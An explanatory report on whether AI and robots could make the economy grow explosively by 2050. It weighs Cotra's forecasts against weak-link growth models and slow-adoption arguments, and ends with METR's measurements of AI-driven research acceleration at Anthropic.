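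Epoch AI reports that Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labor and found that it could double within weeks. Binder calculates that with current technology and at today's costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

He doesn't expect minerals to stop the growth. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in his automated economy, so even much higher mining costs would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, and their effect on the climate would become a problem before they ran short.

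The Earth's surface area may be a tighter limit. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure, a 1,000-fold rise in energy use would take it from 0.01% to about 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. To supply that much, solar panels that turn a quarter of sunlight into electricity would have to cover at least 40% of the planet, and land covers only 29%. So if robots started to double output every year, growth could continue for about a decade before it required much more efficient energy use, heavy reliance on other sources or a move into space.

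### Experiments that take time

Robots can make more robots without any new science, but near-light-speed spacecraft and molecular nanotechnology would require it. Cotra has written that AIs would likely develop technologies like these within a year or two of automating research. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AIs would get much better very quickly once they did all the AI research. It is less sure that enough brilliant AIs could then build these technologies in a couple of years, because almost nobody has worked out how hard they are to build.

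Some research has to wait for physical experiments. Suppose a battery project needs 20 rounds of testing, and each round takes a month in the lab and a month of human thought. The project takes 40 months. An AI that thinks instantly cuts this to 20. To go faster, it has to learn more from each round, perhaps by running thousands of tests side by side or by simulating most of them first. If it then needs only five rounds, the project takes five months, which is eight times faster. The project would have to take three days to match the 400 years of progress per year in the most extreme reading of Cotra's claim.

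If AI suggests ideas faster than labs can test them, testing will limit how fast research can progress. A better AI might reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing more promising ideas to test. Automated labs could also run many more tests at once, but this wouldn't shorten a ten-year test of whether a product lasts ten years.

Cotra thinks AIs might bypass robots by developing tiny machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee agrees that enough smart AIs would probably find something, but he thinks it could plausibly take a completely different technology and decades of work. This route depends heavily on experiments, and neither has an estimate of how many it would require.

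Epoch AI proposes a way to replace such guesses. A researcher would pick one technology, define it exactly, and estimate how long a given number of AIs with given abilities and equipment would take to build it. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build it in a few years, smarter ones could too. Binder's work on solar power is the only public example Epoch AI could think of.

Such studies can be right about what is possible long before anyone builds it. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, and a rocket reached space 41 years later. An AI could probably have done his calculation in seconds, but it is much less clear how many of the 41 years it could have saved, because engineers also had to build engines, test them and find out why they failed.

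## What could keep growth close to its present rate?

Even if AIs could design better machines and robots could build them, some steps might still take as long as they do now. A step that nobody can speed up limits everything that depends on it, and economists call it a weak link. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this idea. Slow adoption, regulation and a preference for human work could also hold growth down.

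The usual example of a weak link is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the accident partly inspired a theory of economic development by Michael Kremer, who also built the model of population and ideas described earlier.

### The arithmetic of a slow step

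Suppose a project takes 100 days, and on five of them everyone waits for a permit. If AI does the other 95 days of work instantly, the project takes five days, so it goes 20 times faster. No AI, however clever, can improve on that without changing how permits work. In general, if a share s of the time stays fixed and AI does the rest k times faster:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

As k grows, the speedup approaches 1/s.

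This rule makes the most extreme reading of Cotra's claim very hard to satisfy. To make 400 years of progress every year, researchers would need s below 0.25%, which means less than 22 hours of unavoidable waiting in a year of work. To make a century of progress in a decade, they would need s below 10%. The mildest reading, a 30-fold rise in income per person by 2050, requires about seven years of progress per year, so s could be as high as 14%.

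The rule assumes that the project needs every task in fixed proportions. In practice, a company might pick a design that needs no permit. It could also apply for 20 permits at once, which would let it finish more projects but wouldn't speed up any one of them.

### When tasks can partly replace each other

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, also used in the earlier dispute over AI labor and computing power. When σ is 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. Weak links matter as long as σ is below 1.

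The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied a model of this kind to AI in 2017. They emphasized that bottlenecks could limit how much automation speeds up growth, but found that growth can explode if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the search for ideas. This summary comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), in which Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti develop the argument and try to quantify it.

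They begin by asking what would happen if machines could suddenly do some tasks in unlimited amounts. If s is now the share of GDP that goes to all the other tasks, output rises by this factor:

gain = (1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so at that value unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. They then assume that all the thinking people do for pay makes up a third of GDP, in which case an unlimited amount of it would raise output by only about 19%. According to Conversable Economist, Jones also gets 19% in a summer 2026 article when AI replaces half of all economic inputs, which is what the formula gives if σ is 0.2.

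That 19% is probably the most striking number on the skeptics' side, but it depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people and machines that AI replaces do nothing else. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, they would raise the output of those tasks by a factor of 1/s. Multiplying the two effects gives:

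gain with everyone moved = (1/s)^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ is zero, this gives the 1/s rule again. When σ is 0.3, unlimited thinking raises output by 78% instead of 19%. Office workers can't all become electricians, at least not quickly, so the true figure should lie between the two. Both figures leave out any new technology that thinking would produce.

The table shows how much of today's economy could stay unautomated while output still rose 30-fold or 400-fold.

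| σ | 30-fold, nobody moves | 30-fold, everyone moves | 400-fold, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | 3.3% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 0.0001% | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 18% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% |

When the elasticity σ is low, whether people can change jobs matters more than its exact value. At σ = 0.3, the economy could grow 30-fold with 9% of it still unautomated if everyone moved into that 9%. If nobody moved, it could grow that much only with all but 0.04% of it automated.

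### Simulating the next century

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast automation had progressed in the past. They had ChatGPT list tasks that have been essential in an industry for decades, such as installing windshields, and then estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. They call this step "heroic". The estimates imply that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

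This history is good evidence for the skeptics. Machines took over about half of all tasks in 73 years, and growth didn't speed up. But if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in productivity would have been lost, by their estimate, because tasks would have stayed with people, who improve much more slowly than machines.

The estimates are fragile, though. Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the gap falls to 0.1 points. The abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduced in February put a similar measure at 5 points or more, so the estimates had already changed a lot by the end of March.

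Their simulations let machines do research as well as production, so automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been with steady growth.

Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks. In one version, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In another, 3% of tasks always need a person, and growth ends up near 0.5%, the rate at which people improve. Growth looks the same in these versions for the next 75 years, so we can't tell from steady growth today whether machines will ever take over the last tasks.

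The faster simulation assumes that every machine improves as quickly as computers have. In the March paper, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), presented at Stanford in May, updates the growth figures to 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040.

In the updated version, income per person in 2050 is 23.5 times what it would be with steady 2% growth. That is about 43 times the 2020 level, which is more than the 30-fold rise since 10,000 BC. So a model built to show how weak links restrain growth can still produce roughly the change Cotra describes by 2050.

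But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, and real incomes grew much more slowly than that. If the same path started in 2026, a rough calculation suggests income would rise ninefold by 2050. Jones treats this case as an extreme and thinks the future will likely be a mix of it and the slow case. He told his Stanford audience that growth could explode, "but slowly", and that he expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

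Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that even the fast simulation automates work too slowly. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably keep doing some jobs for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI to do such work better than people by about 2030, wherever growth requires it. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy, whose supply robots can expand, and growth would reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

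The reply identifies the right disagreement. In the model, people hold growth back because they improve by only 0.5% a year and nobody can manufacture more of them. A robot electrician would remove both limits. But the blogger's main evidence is AI's rapid progress on computer tasks, and he simply claims that this progress carries over to physical work. Lee's examples of delivery robots and self-driving cars, discussed in the previous section, give reason to doubt the 2030 date.

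### GATE and its bottlenecks

Epoch AI's *GATE* model (March 2025) gives much faster growth, even though it also includes weak links. In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do a growing share of tasks. "Digital workers" then produce more output, some of which pays for more AI.

In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can pass 20% a year with the default settings when AI can do just 30% of all tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50 to 70% of tasks.

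Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, found this too aggressive and added three things that might slow growth. They assumed that companies underinvest because competitors copy their research, that investors see an even chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and that workers who lose their tasks to AI never take up others. The last is the pessimistic assumption behind Jones and Tonetti's 19%. With all three included, growth still reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still explodes at around full automation.

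GATE's results differ from Jones and Tonetti's partly because the two use different elasticities. GATE's default corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, and at that value the formula above gives a gain of about 84% from unlimited thinking, even if nobody changes jobs. But Potlogea and Ho report that even much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration. They think this is mainly because an economy can add AI workers far faster than human ones.

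The model has made some bad predictions. Its default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. It also puts the optimal AI spending for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while the largest commitments they could point to were around $500 billion. They can't fully explain the gap, and admit that investors may see something the model leaves out.

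Robots are one possible bottleneck. The GATE model assumes that software alone can replace people at any task, so it leaves out the problems described in the previous section. *On not feeling the AGI* argues that it also ignores regulatory, legal and social frictions, which may matter most if there is no takeoff. However, the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), notes that the model includes no technological progress outside AI, which could make its growth estimates too low. The model is useful for showing that weak links don't automatically keep growth low, but its dates and percentages deserve much less trust.

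### Slow adoption

Most companies would take years to reorganize around AI even if it could already do all their work. This claim is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and with people in control.

Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion, and finds a speed limit at each stage. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. Factories that switched to electricity, for example, gained little from it until they were reorganized. In an interview with O'Reilly, he said that different factors set the pace of invention and the pace of adoption, which depends on how fast people change their behavior and find new business models.

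He also thinks slow adoption holds back the technology itself. AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet, so it now has to learn by doing real work, which it can do only where people already use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the quality of a single model is much evidence on this question. Interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they called the surge strange and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product changed their minds. By the same reasoning, one very impressive model shouldn't refute their view.

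The economist Tyler Cowen also expects a slow takeoff. In early 2025 he guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. Government, health care and education make up much of a rich economy, and he expects them to adopt AI slowly. Such sectors also tend to take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. If AI discovers ten times as many promising drugs, the time regulators need to approve them limits how quickly they reach patients. An extra half a point a year would make people about 13% richer in 2050 than they would otherwise be.

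AI use has spread quickly, but it is mostly shallow. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, and the resulting gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This implies that AI saves people a quarter of their time during the hours they use it.

These numbers fit Narayanan's view, but they would probably look much the same if Cotra were right. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that past technologies took years or decades to appear in economic data. The figures also describe AI that helps people with their work, while Cotra's claim is about AI that needs no human user. If AI assistance saved a quarter of all working time in the country, it would produce a large one-time gain, not explosive growth.

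Her scenario also doesn't require AI to be adopted throughout the economy. The AIs and robots have to run mines, power plants and chip factories, but not schools or courts. Cowen's argument about spending also applies poorly to an industry that sells mostly to itself. Consumers buy only so many televisions, even when they're cheap, so televisions become a small part of the economy. But a robot factory that uses its output to build more factories can keep expanding until it runs short of something physical.

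An estimate from the research organization RAND is harder for Cotra to dismiss. It compares a world where AI only assists people with one where autonomous AI can replace workers completely, and finds that the economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average in the second. RAND describes its results as an upper bound on the potential gains. At that rate, an economy that would otherwise grow 2% a year would become about four times as large in 25 years. That would be extraordinary by modern standards, but far smaller than the change since people were hunter-gatherers.

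### Rules and the human touch

Rules can create weak links that technology can't remove. If the law requires a licensed person to spend one hour on a task that now takes 100 hours, the task can never be done more than 100 times faster. A robot industry would also need land and permits, and voters could refuse them.

Regulation would probably do more to slow the spread of AI through hospitals and law firms than to stop industrial growth. Stopping growth would require every country that could build a robot industry to restrict it, and to keep the restrictions while other countries were tempted to get ahead. That could happen, especially if people became frightened. But a decision to stop the growth Cotra describes wouldn't be much evidence that the growth was impossible.

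People may also keep buying human work because a human does it. AEI's *The end of work not yet maybe not ever* argues that the human touch often becomes more valuable as people get richer. They pay for live music and personal trainers even though recordings and apps are cheaper, and they may want human caregivers for their parents.

This could hold measured growth down a lot, because statisticians weight each part of the economy by what people spend on it. Suppose machine-made goods grow by 50% a year while human services don't grow at all. The economy grows by 40% if people spend 20% of their money on human services, but by only 5% if they spend 90%.

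In the second case, output of machine-made goods still grows by 50% a year, so after 25 years it would be about 25,000 times as large. The world would look very different despite modest GDP growth. The preference for human work is therefore a good reason to doubt very high GDP growth figures and to expect some jobs to survive, but a weak reason to doubt Cotra's claim about how different 2050 will look.

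### The exchange with Narayanan

In April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan debated these questions in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan held that an AI has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organizations. Collecting that experience takes time, and people don't want to be test subjects while the AI makes expensive mistakes. A research assistant that writes a poor report does little harm, but a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing costs money.

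Cotra thought AI companies might get around this by training AI on things that are easy to practice, such as games, code and simulations. If what an AI learned there carried over to legal work, it might need 10,000 examples of a lawyer's long projects instead of 10 million. She also suspected that AI is unreliable because it lacks one or two skills, especially noticing its own mistakes and learning from little data. Once AI had those skills, companies might not have to fix its errors one by one.

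Still, they agreed that competition would eventually force companies to let AI make most of their decisions. They also agreed that leading AI companies were aiming for a fully general system, although Narayanan believed these companies had put more work into ordinary products than they wanted to. Both wanted AI companies to reveal more about how they use AI internally.

Narayanan and Cotra disagreed mainly about timing. Narayanan expected AI-run companies to arrive gradually over decades, whatever happened inside the labs. He compared planning for them now to planning for computers in the 1760s. Cotra saw a good chance that the change would take a few years, because the labs might use their best AI almost entirely for research and show the outside world little until late.

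She also said they were asking different questions. Automating every job may take a long time, because it has to wait for the most cautious hospital or law firm. She was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear, and those could come from people or AIs who ignore both regulations and customers. Jones agrees, and warns in his slides that weak links delay the benefits of AI, while harms can come quickly because damage to one link can be enough to cause them.

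Narayanan was unusually specific about what would change his mind:

- A small team builds an agent that reliably does something like planning a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- An AI learns a real-world skill mostly in a lab, such as driving, or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client.
- By 2026, a general assistant can send emails and book flights well enough, straight out of the box, that he would want to use it.
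- Records from inside AI companies show AIs quickly gaining authority in many areas, reaching the level of team leads and handling significant amounts of money.

He said the last of these would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. The staff estimate mentioned earlier, that AI had made Anthropic's research four times as productive, is related but weaker evidence, because an AI can make researchers much faster without anyone trusting it to run a team or spend money.

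Cotra gave no matching list. She did say that progress might require billions of examples for each job, which she would prefer because it would be safer. If training on games and code kept failing to help with messy real work, her case for a fast change would be much weaker. Neither of them knew a good way to measure this, since outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI has learned something new or had already seen it in training.

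### Is there a ceiling at 10%?

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that each side has a ready explanation for why the other is wrong. Skeptics say people always expect the next technology to change everything and are always mistaken. They also know that projects take longer than planned, so they expect a detailed story about robots building robots to leave out delays, and may disbelieve it even if they can find no flaw in it. People who expect rapid change say skeptics always assume bottlenecks, whatever the technology.

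Both explanations are partly true, but neither helps much in judging a particular bottleneck. The skeptics' explanation would have sounded just as convincing shortly before the Industrial Revolution. The other explanation lets people dismiss a real obstacle because earlier ones turned out to be small.

Her own reply is that specific bottlenecks lower the peak of growth but don't hold it at 2% or even 10%. This claim is easier to test. A weak link limits how large the economy can become, but the economy can grow quickly until it reaches that limit. In Binder's earlier example, where people still have to do one task in 20, output could rise 20-fold. Spread over 25 years, that is nearly 13% a year. The results from the models above are more mixed.

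| Model | Assumption | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Automation continues at its historical pace | 2.5% by 2075 |
| RAND | Autonomous AI can replace workers | 3.8 points more than with assistive AI |
| Jones, updated | All machines improve like computers | 7.3% in 2030, 13% in 2040 |
| GATE with added frictions | AI can do 40% of tasks | 12% |
| GATE | AI can do 30% of tasks | over 20% |

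Cotra is right that weak links alone don't create a ceiling at 2% or 10%. Jones and Tonetti use the same elasticity in both simulations, and growth stays near 2% only in the one where machines keep taking over work at the pace of the last 70 years. Her reply is less secure for the 10% ceiling, because RAND's result suggests that growth could stay below 10% even with autonomous AI. Growth near 2% is the natural forecast for anyone who thinks AI is one more technology like the computer, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that AI and robots will soon do nearly everything people do.

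## What do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show?

In Cotra's sequence, AI first automates AI research, years before robots run any factories, so signs that she is right should appear first inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders had little evidence beyond benchmark scores and the companies' own statements. They now also have a randomized trial of AI coding tools and, since last month, an outside team's assessment of one leading company's records.

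### Programmers with and without AI

AI tools made experienced programmers slower in an early 2025 study by METR, where Cotra now works. METR asked open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

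The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, but the gap between what the developers felt and what METR measured is still a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30 to 50% of them kept some tasks out of the study for this reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

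Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's impressions. In one that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap. METR's trial was finding a slowdown in March 2025, though among different people, so the survey's estimates for 2025 and 2026 may both be too high.

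### How long a task can AI finish?

METR is best known for measuring time horizons. It times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI attempt the same tasks. The AI usually succeeds at the short ones and fails at the long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find the AI's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person five hours, and the AI may take more or less time. The AI can't simply replace that person, since it fails at half of such tasks.

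In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If that means 40 hours, AI reached the top of Cotra's likely range before the year ended.

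Faisal also reports that horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months, which makes them ten times as long each year. At that pace, by about the middle of 2028 an AI could do half of the tasks that take a person a full working year.

The exact horizon estimates are becoming less reliable because METR keeps running out of long tasks. The tasks behind its original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. If an AI can do almost every task in a test, its true horizon could be 10 hours or 100. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them takes weeks, so METR more often has to guess how long the tasks would take.

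Statisticians have also questioned the curve. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. For longer tasks, METR's assumption is roughly right. The trend therefore probably exaggerates how much AI improved while horizons were below half an hour, but the newest models have much longer horizons.

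*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A consistent error could still make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the current pace horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so it would barely affect a forecast for 2030. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

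The type of task may matter more than its length. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of them, AIs had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. In another, AIs graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

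Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relates this to training. Companies reward AI for correct answers, which works well when a program can check them, as in mathematics and coding. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Cotra's first step requires AI to make such choices too, so a long horizon on coding tasks is only partial evidence for that step.

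### Faster progress since 2024

If AI were already improving itself, its abilities should be growing faster than before. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* checked for such a speedup using four measures of ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results and tested how well each predicted the later ones.

Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and a combination of mathematics tests. Two straight lines fitted each of these best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models rises two to three times as steeply. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It allows an AI only five attempts at a piece of code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not been training for.

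Most of this acceleration probably came from a new training method that people invented, so progress can double or triple in speed without a feedback loop. A loop would make the line keep bending upward, while a single improvement in method can produce two straight lines. However, Epoch AI could not rule out an upward-bending curve, because several fitted the data nearly as well as two straight lines.

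### Eight times as much code

AI companies can also measure how much work their own staff get done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers merged (added to its shared software) eight times as much code per person as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is based on the number of lines and doesn't account for their quality.

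In July, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what the eightfold rise implies for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their output depends equally on code and on everything else they do:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa's result hardly changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other, staying between 2.75 and 3.1 over a wide range of assumptions. If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less time coding. They must then be coding more than eight times as fast to produce eight times as much, and they can put the time they save into other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to produce the extra lines.

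It matters more whether the new lines are as valuable as the old ones. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they used AI. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up unimportant code the most, researchers become only about twice as productive. Some of the new code does things nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Kwa settled on a speedup of about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with his analysis.

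Anthropic's staff had given a higher figure in March 2026, when their median estimate was that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues used this fourfold gain to test for self-sustaining acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, for the estimate to be right, Anthropic would have to be just as happy to give up AI entirely if its employees instead got four hours of work done in every hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking. Redwood considered this very unlikely, and Kwa's estimate also suggests that the staff were too optimistic.

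AI progress also speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments still need chips. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that weights labor at 0.55 and compute at 0.45. On that estimate, making researchers 2.5 times as fast would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (2.5^0.55).

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

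According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks.

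When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The starting point could also exaggerate the change, because Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025. That period began before reasoning models came out, so those models may have caused part of the speedup.

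Another possibility is that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, and then returned to its old pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Anthropic put Mythos about six points above the old trend on the index, and its next model, Opus 4.7, only one point above. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out a jump with no lasting acceleration.

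A one-time jump combined with a lasting speedup also fits the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A rough calculation gives a similar result. The index has been rising by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. If six of the 29 points came from a one-time increase in model size, the other 23 are still about 1.5 times the old rate. So a lasting speedup of about 1.5 times has better support in the public data than a full doubling.

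METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speedup, AI alone sped up progress about 1.7-fold.

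AI was still mostly helping people. METR found that it could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

Anthropic could remove anything confidential from the report, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

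Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment. METR took no payment and controlled its own conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had some reason to welcome a finding of fast progress. The hidden evidence may well be stronger than the public evidence, but outsiders cannot check this.

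### From a doubling to a tenfold speedup

A day after METR published its assessment, Cotra argued that the doubling was a bigger deal than it sounded. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, she reasoned, it must be making each researcher about ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would duplicate some work.

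Her first step uses effective compute:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

Efficiency and training compute multiply, so their growth rates on a logarithmic scale add up. If efficiency used to grow at rate a and compute at rate c, overall progress grew at a + c. For that rate to double while compute keeps growing at c, efficiency has to grow at 2(a + c) − c, or 2a + c, which is 2 + c/a times its old rate.

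Cotra estimates this factor at 2.5 to 3, which agrees with the figures from Cunningham and colleagues. Computing power has grown about threefold a year, while estimates for software range from threefold to tenfold. Threefold software growth gives a c/a of 1 and a factor of 3, while tenfold growth gives a c/a of 0.48 and a factor of about 2.5. This step seems sound as long as the index tracks effective compute. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so a one-point gain on the index may not represent the same improvement as before.

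Cotra then assumes that labor and experiments are equally important for finding better algorithms:

growth of efficiency = constant × labor^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If compute for experiments stays on its old path, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup in efficiency. Because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times for efficiency, which implies 4 to 9 times as much labor.

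The table shows how much the result depends on her assumptions. It assumes that software improved tenfold a year before the speedup.

| Overall speedup due to AI | Efficiency grows | Labor speedup, equal weights | Labor speedup, compute has two-thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.4 times as fast | 2.1 | 3 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.6 times as fast | 2.5 | 4 |
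| 1.7 (80% of the index's acceleration) | 2 times as fast | 4.1 | 8 |
| 2 (Cotra's starting point) | 2.5 times as fast | 6.1 | 15 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 4 times as fast | 16 | 62 |

The last column uses Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute accounts for two-thirds of research. If experiments matter more, researchers have to work faster to produce the same overall speedup. If extra labor were useless without extra experiments, no amount of speeding up researchers could have doubled progress. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, this strictest version of the compute bottleneck is probably wrong.

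The assumption about experiment compute is harder to defend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic could still have given its researchers more chips for experiments. If they had twice as many chips as the old trend implied, they would need to work only about three times as fast, instead of six. Unusually fast hiring would also mean that less of the speedup came from AI.

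Cotra's last step raises the range of 4 to 9 to about 10, because good ideas run out sooner when research moves faster. Her allowance for this can be roughly checked. The number of researchers and computing power each grew about threefold a year while progress was steady. If efficiency grows twice as fast, ideas also get harder to find twice as fast, so labor and compute together have to grow ninefold a year. If compute still grows only threefold and the two have equal weight, labor has to grow 27-fold, because √(27 × 3) = 9. If staff numbers still triple each year, AI has to make each person nine times faster every year just to maintain the new pace.

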